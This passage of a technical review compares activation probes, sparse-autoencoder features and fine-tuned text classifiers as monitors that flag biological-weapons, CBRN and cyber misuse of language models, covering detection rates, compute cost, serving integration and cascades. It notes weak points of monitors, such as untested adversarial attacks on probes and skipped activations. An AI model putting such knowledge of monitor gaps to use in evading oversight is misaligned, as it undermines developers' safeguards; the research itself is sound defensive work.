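SAE features sometimes outperform raw activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, holding out each dataset in turn for testing. SAE features did better on Gemma 3, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3% for raw activations, but worse on Llama 3.1, with a pooled AUROC of 0.838 against 0.912. A result from one model and its SAE may therefore not hold for another.

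Fomin's results also weaken the argument that interpretable features can be expected to ignore accidental cues. On Llama, a classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy using features and 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer. Between 28% and 44% of the 50 most heavily weighted features owed much of their weight to particular datasets. Deleting the 14 such features found on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them. When a feature reveals a spurious cue, correcting the training data is probably better than deleting the feature.

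The evidence on other languages is mixed as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The advantage Bricken and colleagues found for SAE features on translated prompts may depend on their particular SAE, perhaps because it was trained on so much biology.

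### Asking the model a question first

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared sparse autoencoder features with two methods that ask the model about the text. They tested GPT-4o on harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews, but not on biology. The simplest method is to show the model a passage, ask whether it contains violence, for example, and measure how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". This needs no training data. Prompted probing uses the same question but trains a probe on the activations at the end of it. The suffix probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried on biology works this way.

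When training data was scarce, prompted probing performed best and clearly beat a plain last-token probe. With plenty of data, max-pooled features did about as well as prompted probing, and all the probes could outperform simply asking the model. Combining prompted probing with features did not improve results substantially. The researchers also trained on one kind of text and tested on another, in four settings. Prompted probing always matched or beat the plain probe, but features sometimes did worse than the plain probe, notably when trained on English and tested on other languages.

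Tillman and Mossing are more favourable to features than Kantamneni and colleagues are, but they did not include an attention probe. Their test sets were small, with 149 positive examples for harassment. They report that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks.

Prompted probing requires extra inference, and the amount depends on where the question goes. In Tillman and Mossing's setup, the model rereads the whole conversation as a passage to judge. All categories of harm can share one reading if the question comes only at the end, but each needs its own full reading if the question comes both before and after the passage. Another method needs less computation because it adds the question directly to the conversation the model has just processed, whose intermediate results are still in memory.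 *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes doing this on a temporary copy, which the system discards after reading the activations.

For an invented 2,000-token conversation and 50-token questions, the extra tokens to process would be:

| Method | One category | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Question before and after the passage | 2,050 | 10,250 |
| Question after the passage only | 2,050 | 2,250 |
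| Question added to the stored conversation | 50 | 250 |

Even the lightest version of prompted probing takes more computation than a plain probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an overhead of about 3% of the main model's computation for their suffix probe and 0.1% for the moving-average probe, although both figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. The suffix also delays the start of the response. It helped little on biology prompts, perhaps because the advantage Tillman and Mossing saw with scarce data disappears when training prompts are plentiful. Prompted probing looks more useful for a newly identified kind of misuse with only a few dozen examples.

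### Features outside the laboratory

No AI developer appears to have disclosed a production misuse monitor that uses SAE features. The nearest published case, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), describes a system that finds names, addresses and other personal details in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained the classifiers on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Classifiers using SAE features transferred better than those using raw activations, including attention probes. A fine-tuned text model matched the SAE classifiers when scoring required the exact boundaries of each detail and beat them when partial matches counted.

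The Rakuten result is relevant because developers of biology monitors also train mainly on synthetic text and need their monitors to work on real users. But picking out a phone number is very different from judging whether a laboratory question is dangerous. Goodfire suggests that the token-by-token task, the Japanese text and a smaller SAE may explain why its findings differ from earlier ones. In the biology test, features had an advantage on the synthetic prompts but not on the human set.

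A more recent biology study used features to examine refusals rather than detect misuse. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) spent a hackathon weekend building a score that compares a model's visible response with its internal features, using 75 prompts and small models. On Gemma 4, the scores for answers and refusals did not overlap, averaging 0.896 and 0.249. However, the formula uses the label "comply" or "refuse" as an input, and scores barely varied within each group (standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004), so most of the gap probably comes from the labels rather than the features.

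DeLeeuw also found that supposed refusal features were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that Gemma 2 was answering. The features may have been detecting biology in general. On a differently worded set of prompts, the score ranked the levels of danger in the wrong order. The study is preliminary, as DeLeeuw acknowledges, but it shows how easily people can read too much into a feature's name.

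Features may be more useful in other kinds of biological AI. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) studied models that predict and design proteins, and found that at certain points in the network, features identified hazardous designs significantly better than raw activations did. Those models process molecular structures, so the result has little bearing on chatbot conversations.

### When features earn their cost

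Running an SAE can take little compute. The one Fomin used on Llama 3.1 turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features. Computing them all takes about 537 million multiplications per token, or roughly 7% of what the 8-billion-parameter model itself uses. A monitor that uses only 1,000 features can skip the rest, which reduces this to about 4 million, or 0.05%. This shortcut works only if whether a feature is active doesn't depend on the other features. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so they have to compute every feature to rank them.

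Most of the compute goes into building the SAE. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then on another 7.7 billion from chats, and a developer would probably have to repeat at least part of this training for a new model. That is easier to justify if many monitors use the same SAE. For a single biology monitor with tens of thousands of labelled prompts, a plain probe with good pooling is the better starting point, and SAE features should replace it only if they do better on prompts from real users.

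The strongest argument for features is that they help developers check training data. Smith and colleagues noticed through a feature that their harmless prompts included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions, and they corrected this before comparing classifiers. Such a check can use an SAE from a different model than the one being monitored, and it adds no computation when the monitored model answers users. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by running a plain probe over a large body of ordinary text and looking at the passages that scored highest. This method is worth trying before building an SAE.

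Features could also help explain flagged requests to the staff who review them. A developer could screen all traffic with a plain probe and compute features only for the requests it flags, which would limit the extra computation. Reviewers would need to treat the explanations with care, since automatic descriptions of features can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places and people with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

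## Do probes catch as many harmful biology requests as text classifiers?

The best probes catch roughly as many recorded biology and CBRN attacks as some fine-tuned text classifiers, but the simplest probes do much worse. The ranking also depends on the test. In one set of experiments, the same kind of probe tied with a text classifier on biology, beat it on chemistry and lost to it on general risks. Few published comparisons report biology separately, so some of the evidence covers CBRN as a whole or cyber misuse.

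### The direct test on biological weapons

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and text classifiers on the same set of roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them on roughly 6,500 harmful prompts about biological weapons. They made about 4,000 of these by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions, using some techniques that were not in the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers and gotten a harmful response from the model. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many requests that sound dangerous, though few concern CBRN.

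The text classifiers were language models from the same family as the monitored model. Running them took about 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% or 100% as much computation as running the monitored model itself. By log-space AUROC, the order from worst to best was:

1. the mean probe
2. the 0.6% classifier
3. the 2% classifier
4. the moving-average (EMA) probe and the suffix probe, about level
5. the 9% classifier
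6. the 25% classifier and a single retrained layer, about level
7. the full-size classifier

The single retrained layer is a compromise between a probe and a text classifier. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the main model's last layer to judge whether a prompt was harmful. Like a probe, the copy takes the main model's activations as input, but it processes them with a full language model layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Since one layer performed almost as well as the full-size classifier, the activations must already contain most of the information needed to recognise harmful prompts. The linear probes probably fell short because a weighted sum of the activations is too simple to extract all of it.

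The retrained layer also did better on the test than its training results suggested. Its error was as high as that of much smaller classifiers on prompts like those in the training data, but it did far better than they did on the test prompts. The researchers attribute this to the larger model it builds on, which they say helps it handle unfamiliar prompts. A developer who picked a monitor by its error on synthetic validation data could therefore pick the wrong one.

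Two features of the test probably favour the probes. First, the people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were trying to get past text classifiers, so their prompts may exploit weaknesses that text classifiers share. Nobody had tried to fool the probes, and a live attack on them could change the ranking. Second, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, so the smaller ones got less. They say that more data, or training small models to imitate large ones, might shift the comparison in favour of small text classifiers.

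### A better probe on recorded CBRN attacks

The all-layer probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2026 was much stronger. They compared it with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. All three classified whole exchanges, with thresholds set so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, or roughly 100, on the same set of about 7,000 CBRN red-team exchanges that the researchers used to test their training changes. It caught more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

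This looks like a large improvement on the 2025 result. Anthropic has said that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation. If Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 differ by a similar factor, the two text classifiers use about 25% and 8% as much computation as the main model. The 2025 probes did worse than a 9% classifier, while the 2026 probe did better than one at about 8% and almost as well as one at about 25%. The comparison is rough because the models, test data and range of weapons all changed between the two experiments.

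The 1.4% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged the response at any point, even if most of the harmful text had already appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the result does not cover longer conversations.

The choice of threshold matters more for biology. WildChat is mostly ordinary chat, and the researchers found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. If they had set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of scientists' conversations, the probe's threshold would have had to rise more than the classifiers', and the probe would probably have missed more attacks. The near-tie therefore applies to a chatbot with general users, and the gap could be wider on a service for biologists. The researchers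 did not report biology separately from the other CBRN categories.

### One method in three domains

He and colleagues compared their probe, which averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text, with a text classifier built from the same open-weight model it monitors. They fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights alone. On Llama 3.1, this meant training about 90 million numbers for the classifier, compared with 262,000 for the probe. These are their log-space AUROCs:

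| Domain | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemistry | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes text | 66.50% | 74.00% |

The probe and the classifier tied on biology, since scores in the study can vary by a few points between training runs. This is a good result for the probe because the classifier was as large as the monitored model, whereas probes in the Anthropic experiments matched only classifiers much smaller than the main model. But the Llama 3.1 model in the study has only 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the classifier for a single pass through the data. A developer would probably put more work into a production classifier.

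The biology figure is also an average of two different tests. The probe scored 96.00% at separating red-team attacks from ordinary WildChat conversations, but 68.29% when both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology. For the classifier, He and colleagues report only the average, 82.40%. That could come from scores of about 96% and 69%, much like the probe's, or about 90% and 75%. In the second case, the classifier would be clearly better at the harder task, the one that matters most to biologists.

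The probe's lead on chemistry also calls for some caution. The text does not specify which model the chemistry figures describe. The probe's results on individual chemistry datasets average 81.7% for Llama 3.1 and 76.2% for Qwen3, so the figures may describe Qwen3. The researchers also chose which activations to use for each domain based on how well they performed. On chemistry, the chosen activations scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than the more usual residual stream, which could account for much of the probe's ten-point lead.

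### Why the ranking changes

The choice of harmless examples can change a score as much as the choice of attacks. In the chemistry tests on Llama 3.1, He and colleagues compared the same 895 attacks with each of several harmless collections. The probe's log-space AUROC was 99.9% against exam questions but 68.0% against chemistry questions from real WildChat users. A probe and a text classifier may misclassify different harmless texts, so changing the collection could change which one scores higher.

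*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives an extreme example, though its requests were not specific to biology. The researchers trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. With Llama, the original threshold blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. A harmful request can score higher than the legitimate request on its own topic but lower than a legitimate request on another topic, so no single threshold works for every topic.

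Differences between training data and test data also affect the ranking. For chemistry, He and colleagues trained on single synthetic questions and tested on human-written attacks. A monitor with more trainable parameters can fit the training questions more closely, including quirks that are missing from real attacks. This could explain why the small probe beat the classifier. It would also explain why LoRA did better than fine-tuning all the classifier's weights, for every model and dataset the researchers tried, and why the retrained layer in the Anthropic experiment did better than its training error suggested.

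That explanation does not fit the general high-stakes results, where the training data was also synthetic but the classifier did better. "High-stakes" text here means any conversation that could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice, whether or not the user means harm. He and colleagues suggest that probes designed for streaming do worse on these tests because the definition is loose and the texts average only about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the CBRN exchanges. But the streaming design seems to be only part of the problem. On Llama 3.1, an attention probe that reads the whole text averaged 69.7% across the six test sets, about three points better than their streaming probe but four points behind the classifier.

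The difference may depend on what a language model has already learned. "High-stakes" has an everyday meaning, so a model that reads the text can apply it with little training. But the model needs examples to learn the finer distinctions that a biological weapons policy makes between permitted and restricted content. The text classifier loses some of its advantage when it and the probe depend on the same examples.

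McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this idea in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They created the six test sets that He and colleagues later used, and trained probes on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. By AUROC, the probes did about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Large models that were prompted but not trained for the task were among the best monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

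### The cyber result

The strongest results for a probe come from cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues report that their recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large language model. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The table compares the two monitors on three tasks, including separate requests from the public benchmark CyberSecEval. Its 1% and 5% settings are the limit on flagged harmless conversations.

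| What the monitor judges | Setting | Harmful flagged: probe | Harmful flagged: Kimi K3 | Harmless flagged: probe | Harmless flagged: Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of a conversation | 5% | 93.1% | 72.7% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Chunks of a conversation | 1% | 65.0% | 27.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Whole conversations | 5% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Whole conversations | 1% | 80.2% | 64.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
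| Isolated requests | 5% | 78.7% | 75.5% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Isolated requests | 1% | 67.6% | 57.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The probe's 20-point lead on chunks at the 5% setting came with more false alarms. On a test set of about 25,000 harmful chunks and 92,000 harmless ones, it caught about 5,100 more harmful chunks than Kimi K3 and flagged about 3,300 more harmless ones. The probe still led at equal false-positive rates. Its advantage was largest on the model's own harmful replies and actions, where it caught 92.4% and Kimi K3 caught 67.5%. On users' requests, the figures were 94.7% and 84.9%.

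When the task was to detect harm anywhere in a conversation, the probe's lead shrank to 1.5 points at the 5% setting but stayed at 15 points at the 1% setting. The probe is therefore much better at locating harm, but its advantage in identifying harmful conversations depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts.

The competing monitors were also at a disadvantage because only the probe was trained on the study's labels, which covered about a million chunks. Alfano and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and two other general-purpose models a written policy and asked each for a single score per chunk. The test labels came from the same automated process as the training labels, so the probe had also learned how that process tends to decide unclear cases. The researchers did not test a text model fine-tuned on the same chunks, which might have closed much of the gap. Anthropic's biology classifiers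 are fine-tuned, so the cyber result is weak evidence that a probe would beat them.

The text monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At its 5% setting, the monitor using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 74.8% of harmful requests and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. The probe at its 1% setting flagged nearly as many harmless requests (2.0%) but caught only 67.6% of the harmful ones. All three text monitors also beat the probe on the area under the curve up to a 10% false-positive rate, although the smallest lead was within the margin of error. The researchers had trained the probe on long sessions of an AI agent using tools, but many biology questions arrive as a single chat message, so the isolated requests may be closer to actual use.

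### A narrow text classifier for biology

A text classifier for one kind of biology request can be small and need little training data. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built BioSafe-Guard to recognise requests to design toxic proteins. They fine-tuned a small language model, already trained on biomedical papers, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless protein-design prompts. It blocked 624 of 631 harmful prompts that were not in its training data (98.9%) and 3 of 300 harmless protein prompts (1.0%).

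General-purpose safety classifiers did much worse on the same prompts. With Llama 3.1 as the protected model, which refused almost nothing by itself, Llama Guard blocked 84.2% of the harmful prompts and 11.3% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google, blocked 24.7% of the harmful prompts and 9.3% of the harmless ones. Comparing a specialised biology probe only with classifiers like these would therefore make the probe look better than it is.

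The near-perfect score comes from a narrow test. Quan and colleagues generated most of the test from a single English template, and the training and test prompts draw on the same protein database. When they rewrote harmful requests to look like legitimate research, detection fell to 92.0%. They did not compare BioSafe-Guard with a probe, so nobody knows whether a probe trained on the same 600 prompts would do as well.

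A second classifier from the same study shows that a narrow test can be misleading. It was an ordinary language model, similar in design to BioSafe-Guard but without the biomedical background, trained on the same 600 prompts. It blocked 97.5% of the harmful prompts and only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts. But when it screened biology exam questions for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the share of correct answers fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, apparently because it was blocking ordinary biology. With BioSafe-Guard, the share was 93.2%.

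Text monitors also have trouble when the dangerous part of a response is not ordinary language. Quan and colleagues asked five language models to judge protein sequences that other models had generated. The best judge recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that specialised software had flagged as plausible and probably toxic. A probe on the model that generates the sequence might do better if the activations reflect what the protein does, but this would need to be tested separately.

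### How much harmful training data a probe needs

Real examples of people seeking help with biological weapons are rare, so a monitor that needs fewer of them has an advantage. Some methods need no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons in open-weight models by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

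A few positive examples can be enough to train a useful probe for an easy task. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using between one and ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each, raising AUROC for the five best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

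Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the synthetic text. Harmless biology conversations are plentiful, so a developer could try adding many of them as negative examples when a new kind of misuse appears. But spam is a much simpler concept than a dangerous laboratory request, and when the researchers switched from emails to text messages, extra negative examples slightly reduced detection at low false-positive rates.

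Asking the monitored model a question can make up for some missing training data. Tillman and Mossing found this with small training sets. *Prompted to Discriminate* found that adding a classification question helped a probe detect malicious inputs on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Even a question with placeholder categories improved the probe's ranking of inputs, and naming the real categories, "malicious" and "benign", also raised detection at low false-positive rates on some models. The paper recommends keeping the question broad, because wording tailored to one benchmark worked less well on others.

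Probes seem to need less data than large text classifiers. In the high-stakes experiments, McKenzie and colleagues found that probes learned from limited data about as efficiently as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, and more efficiently than one with 8 billion. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved a probe trained on synthetic text. With more such examples, probes outperformed the instructed 70-billion-parameter model. Even when the researchers had 256 real examples, training on both real and synthetic data worked better than training on real data alone.

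Studies differ on when more training data stops helping. The CBRN probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built stopped improving after about a quarter of their training exchanges, while the cyber probe was still improving at about a million labelled chunks. The probes' designs probably explain much of the difference. The CBRN probe computes a weighted sum and learns from one label per exchange, so it has less to gain from further examples. The cyber probe also has to learn which information to carry forward from earlier in a conversation and exactly where the harm occurs.

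The source of the data may matter more than the amount. At the 1% setting, the cyber probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' synthetic collection but only 72.7% of those from real deployment, even though more than half of its training conversations came from deployment. The biology probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested was trained only on synthetic data and tested on prompts from synthetic disguises and recruited attackers, so its detection rate on real attempts to misuse biology could be considerably lower.

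## How much does a probe save, and should it work alone?

A probe adds almost no arithmetic to running a language model, but building one into a live service can still reduce the service's capacity by a few percent and delay the start of each answer. Developers have got the best results by using a probe to screen every conversation and a text classifier to check only the few percent that look suspicious. Anthropic has tested this combination on CBRN requests, but Google's results and the best measurements of the effects on capacity and delay come from work on cyber misuse.

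### The arithmetic

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues base their example of 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe that reads every layer then needs this many operations per token:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a text classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations to process the token. The text classifier adds about 15% to that, and the probe adds 0.0007%.

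The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the model. If the model had twice as many layers and twice as many numbers in each, the probe would need 1.5 million operations, and the text classifier would still need over 5,000 times as many.

Probes that use small neural networks or memory need more compute than a weighted sum of one layer's activations, but still very little. The table combines the Gemma example with Alfano and colleagues' estimates for monitors of their model, Beam.

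| Monitor | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers (Gemma example) | 377,000 |
| Attention probe (Beam) | 656,000 |
| Recurrent minGRU probe (Beam) | 688,000 |
| MLP probe without memory (Beam) | 1.3 million |
| Probe with full attention, average over 19,200 tokens (Beam) | 10.7 million |
| Text classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Kimi K3 as a text monitor | 208 billion |

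The recurrent probe needs less computation than the MLP probe because it uses 64 features per token instead of 128. Full attention is the only design in the table whose computation per token grows much as the text gets longer, since it compares each token with all the earlier ones. Despite the extra computation, it located harm only about as well as the recurrent probe.

Comparing a probe with Kimi K3 makes the savings look especially large, because Kimi K3 is a very large general-purpose model that few developers would run on every message. A small fine-tuned classifier is the more realistic alternative, and the 15% in the Gemma example better indicates what a probe can save.

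### What happens on a real server

These estimates leave out the time a server spends moving activations, scheduling the probe's work and waiting for its scores. Alfano and colleagues measured the full effect by building their probe into SGLang, an open-source inference engine (software that runs a language model for many users at once). They served Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs and held back each token until its score arrived, so no unscored text could reach a user. They ran the probe either on one of those four GPUs or on a separate fifth GPU.

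With 64 users at once, the results were:

| Measure | No probe | Shared GPU | Extra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output throughput | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the median delay before the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Throughput stayed within 8% of normal at every number of users tested, from 1 to 64.

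Beam uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0015% to the arithmetic. The throughput loss on the shared GPU was about 3,000 times larger. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore comes from integrating the probe into the engine, and simplifying the probe itself may recover very little of the lost throughput.

The shared arrangement produces more per GPU than adding a fifth GPU for scoring. It delivers 4.8% less per GPU than four GPUs without a probe, while the five-GPU setup delivers about 20% less, even though its total output is 99.4% of the original. The fifth GPU makes sense if response time matters more than using less hardware, or if one scoring GPU can serve several copies of the model, which the researchers did not test.

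Small differences in these measurements mean little. Throughput in runs without a probe drifted by up to 1.4%, more than the 0.6% loss. The shared arrangement also had a slightly longer measurement window, which accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of its 4.8%. The researchers didn't time a text classifier on the same servers, so it's unknown how much of the theoretical saving is achieved in practice.

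Where a monitor sits in the process also affects delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small text classifier can read the prompt in parallel with the main model and finish without delaying the first token. On prompts, it can therefore be faster than a suffix probe, whose added question delays the response. On responses, a probe has the advantage because it can score a token while the model is still producing it, whereas a separate classifier has to wait for the token and then run at least one pass of its own.

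### Fitting a probe into the serving software

Inference engines make it hard to read the right activations. To keep a GPU busy, an engine processes many users' requests together, and the mix changes at every step as requests start, finish or pause. The activations for all these requests arrive in one large table, so at each step a monitor has to work out which request and token each row belongs to.

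*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this bookkeeping for probes that developers supply. The library works with vLLM, another widely used inference engine, but Khatri calls that support experimental. It covers one minor version of vLLM, and Khatri has validated it only with a single worker process running the model. It also requires turning off a vLLM feature that speeds up generation by replaying recorded GPU operations, because the replay bypasses the code that captures activations.

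For models in the Llama family, vLLM postpones adding a layer's MLP output to the residual stream, so simple capture code would record only the MLP output. This bug would be easy to miss because a probe trained on the residual stream would still produce scores, though they would be meaningless. Khatri tests for it by running the same small models in vLLM and in a simpler system and checking that the captured activations agree to within 0.1%.

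The library lets a developer run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe has to return its result before generation continues, so it can stop a response. An asynchronous probe works through a queue of activations in the background and can't slow the response unless the developer allows it. If the queue fills up, the developer must choose between skipping some activations and making the model wait.

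Khatri tested that choice with a deliberately slow probe, which took about twice as long per token as the language model. When the library skipped activations, generation ran at normal speed but the probe processed only about half of them. When the library made the model wait, the probe processed all of them and throughput fell by 53%. Skipping activations may be acceptable for collecting statistics, but not for blocking dangerous biology, because the skipped half could contain the harmful passage.

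An inline probe can also crash or take too long, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the response should then continue unchecked or stop. Stopping is the safer default for biological weapons, but it turns every software fault into a refusal. On vLLM, waiting for one user's probe also delays every other request in the same batch. The engine can't stop a response instantly either, so it usually generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the probe. The user will see any extra tokens unless the service holds tokens back, as Reflection AI did.

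Khatri measured probe speed using GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, on a laptop without a GPU, so the results are weak evidence about large services. Eight inline probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time the model needed, and the total slowdown was too small to distinguish from random variation. A GPU produces tokens much faster, so the same probes could take up a much larger share of the time per token.

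Many probes can run at once without slowing the model much. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 classifiers together in vLLM and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. Each classifier applies a few logical rules, such as "this feature and not that one", to a handful of sparse autoencoder features. Their average accuracy across 24 tasks on Gemma 2 was only 80.49%, about one point below classifiers that used 16,000 features. They are probably not accurate enough to block users by themselves, but the result suggests that a service which already monitors for biological weapons could add probes for other harms with little loss of throughput.

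### The cost of training

A probe that saves compute during use can still require a lot of storage to train, because it learns from activations, which take up far more space than the text they came from. With 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. Activations from all 46 layers in the Gemma example would take up about 377 gigabytes.

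Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on prompts of up to a million tokens. The activations did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts. The probe had a weighted error of 2.38% on their cyber tests. AlphaEvolve designed a better probe that achieved most of the same benefit after training only on short prompts, with an error of 2.53%.

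A probe's weights also fit only the model it was trained on. When a developer releases a new model, someone must collect new activations and train a new probe, whereas a text classifier can still process the new model's output. Retraining a linear probe takes little compute compared with training a language model, but a company that updates its models often will have to retrain and retest the probe each time.

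### Cascades: reading everything cheaply and a little carefully

A cascade uses a cheap monitor to decide which cases deserve an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade with two stages as:

C = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, which reads everything, C₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of harmless cases that the cheap monitor passes to the expensive one. The formula leaves out harmful cases because they are a very small part of real traffic.

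In their biology experiment, the expensive monitor was a text classifier as large as the protected model, so C₂ was 100% of that model's computation. For a given budget, the formula then gives the share of traffic that the large classifier can read:

| Cheap monitor | Its own cost | Share passed on, 10% budget | Share passed on, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
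| Small text classifier | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Single retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium text classifier | 9% | 1% | None |

The compute estimates for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, but they explain the experimental result well. Both worked better than small text classifiers as the low-compute monitor in a cascade. The retrained layer was generally the best choice because it judges prompts more accurately than a probe. But when the compute budget fell below 5%, running the retrained layer used nearly all of it, and the moving-average probe did better. The best cascades reduced the large classifier's compute use more than tenfold with little loss in performance.

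A developer also has to decide what to do with the cases that the cheap monitor considers most dangerous. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used one threshold. The system accepted any prompt below it as harmless and sent everything above it to the large classifier for a decision. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless;
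- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as harmful;
- if the score is in between, a language model decides.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.95. A baking question that scores 0.01 is allowed, a prompt that scores 0.99 counts as an attack, and the language model checks only prompts in between, such as one that scores 0.6. The upper threshold probably saves little computation, because very few real prompts score that high, but it lets the probe classify those prompts as attacks without the language model. This helps if the probe is more reliable than the language model on extreme cases, and hurts if a vaccine researcher's unusual question scores 0.97 and counts as an attack without any further check.

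The two thresholds can be at different distances from the score at which the probe alone would switch from "harmless" to "harmful". Kramár and colleagues first tried equal distances and then let the two thresholds vary separately. Separate thresholds suit monitoring better because a missed attack and a false alarm do different amounts of harm.

### How a weaker monitor can improve a stronger one

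Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade, in which a weaker monitor screens prompts before the full-size classifier, sometimes gave slightly better results than sending every prompt to the classifier. This is surprising because the weaker monitor can only reduce the number of prompts the classifier checks. They suggest that the two make different mistakes, so the weaker one removes more false alarms than real attacks.

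Suppose a large classifier reads 100 harmful prompts and 100,000 harmless ones, and flags 95 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the harmless ones. Now suppose a probe screens the prompts first and clears any that look entirely safe. It clears one of the 95 harmful prompts that the classifier would have caught, but also 40 of the 100 harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. The cascade therefore catches 94 harmful prompts with 60 false alarms. The developer can then lower the classifier's threshold until there are 100 false alarms again, and may catch more than 95 harmful prompts.

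The cascade loses its advantage if the first monitor passes on too few prompts. In this design, every prompt it doesn't pass on counts as harmless, so a very high threshold can make the cascade perform worse than the first monitor alone.

An ensemble exploits the same difference in mistakes more directly by combining the scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a weighted average of the two monitors' logits:

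z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

If the probe gives an attack a logit of 3 and a text classifier gives it −1, averaging them produces a combined logit of 1. With a threshold of 0, the ensemble flags the attack, which the text classifier alone would have missed.

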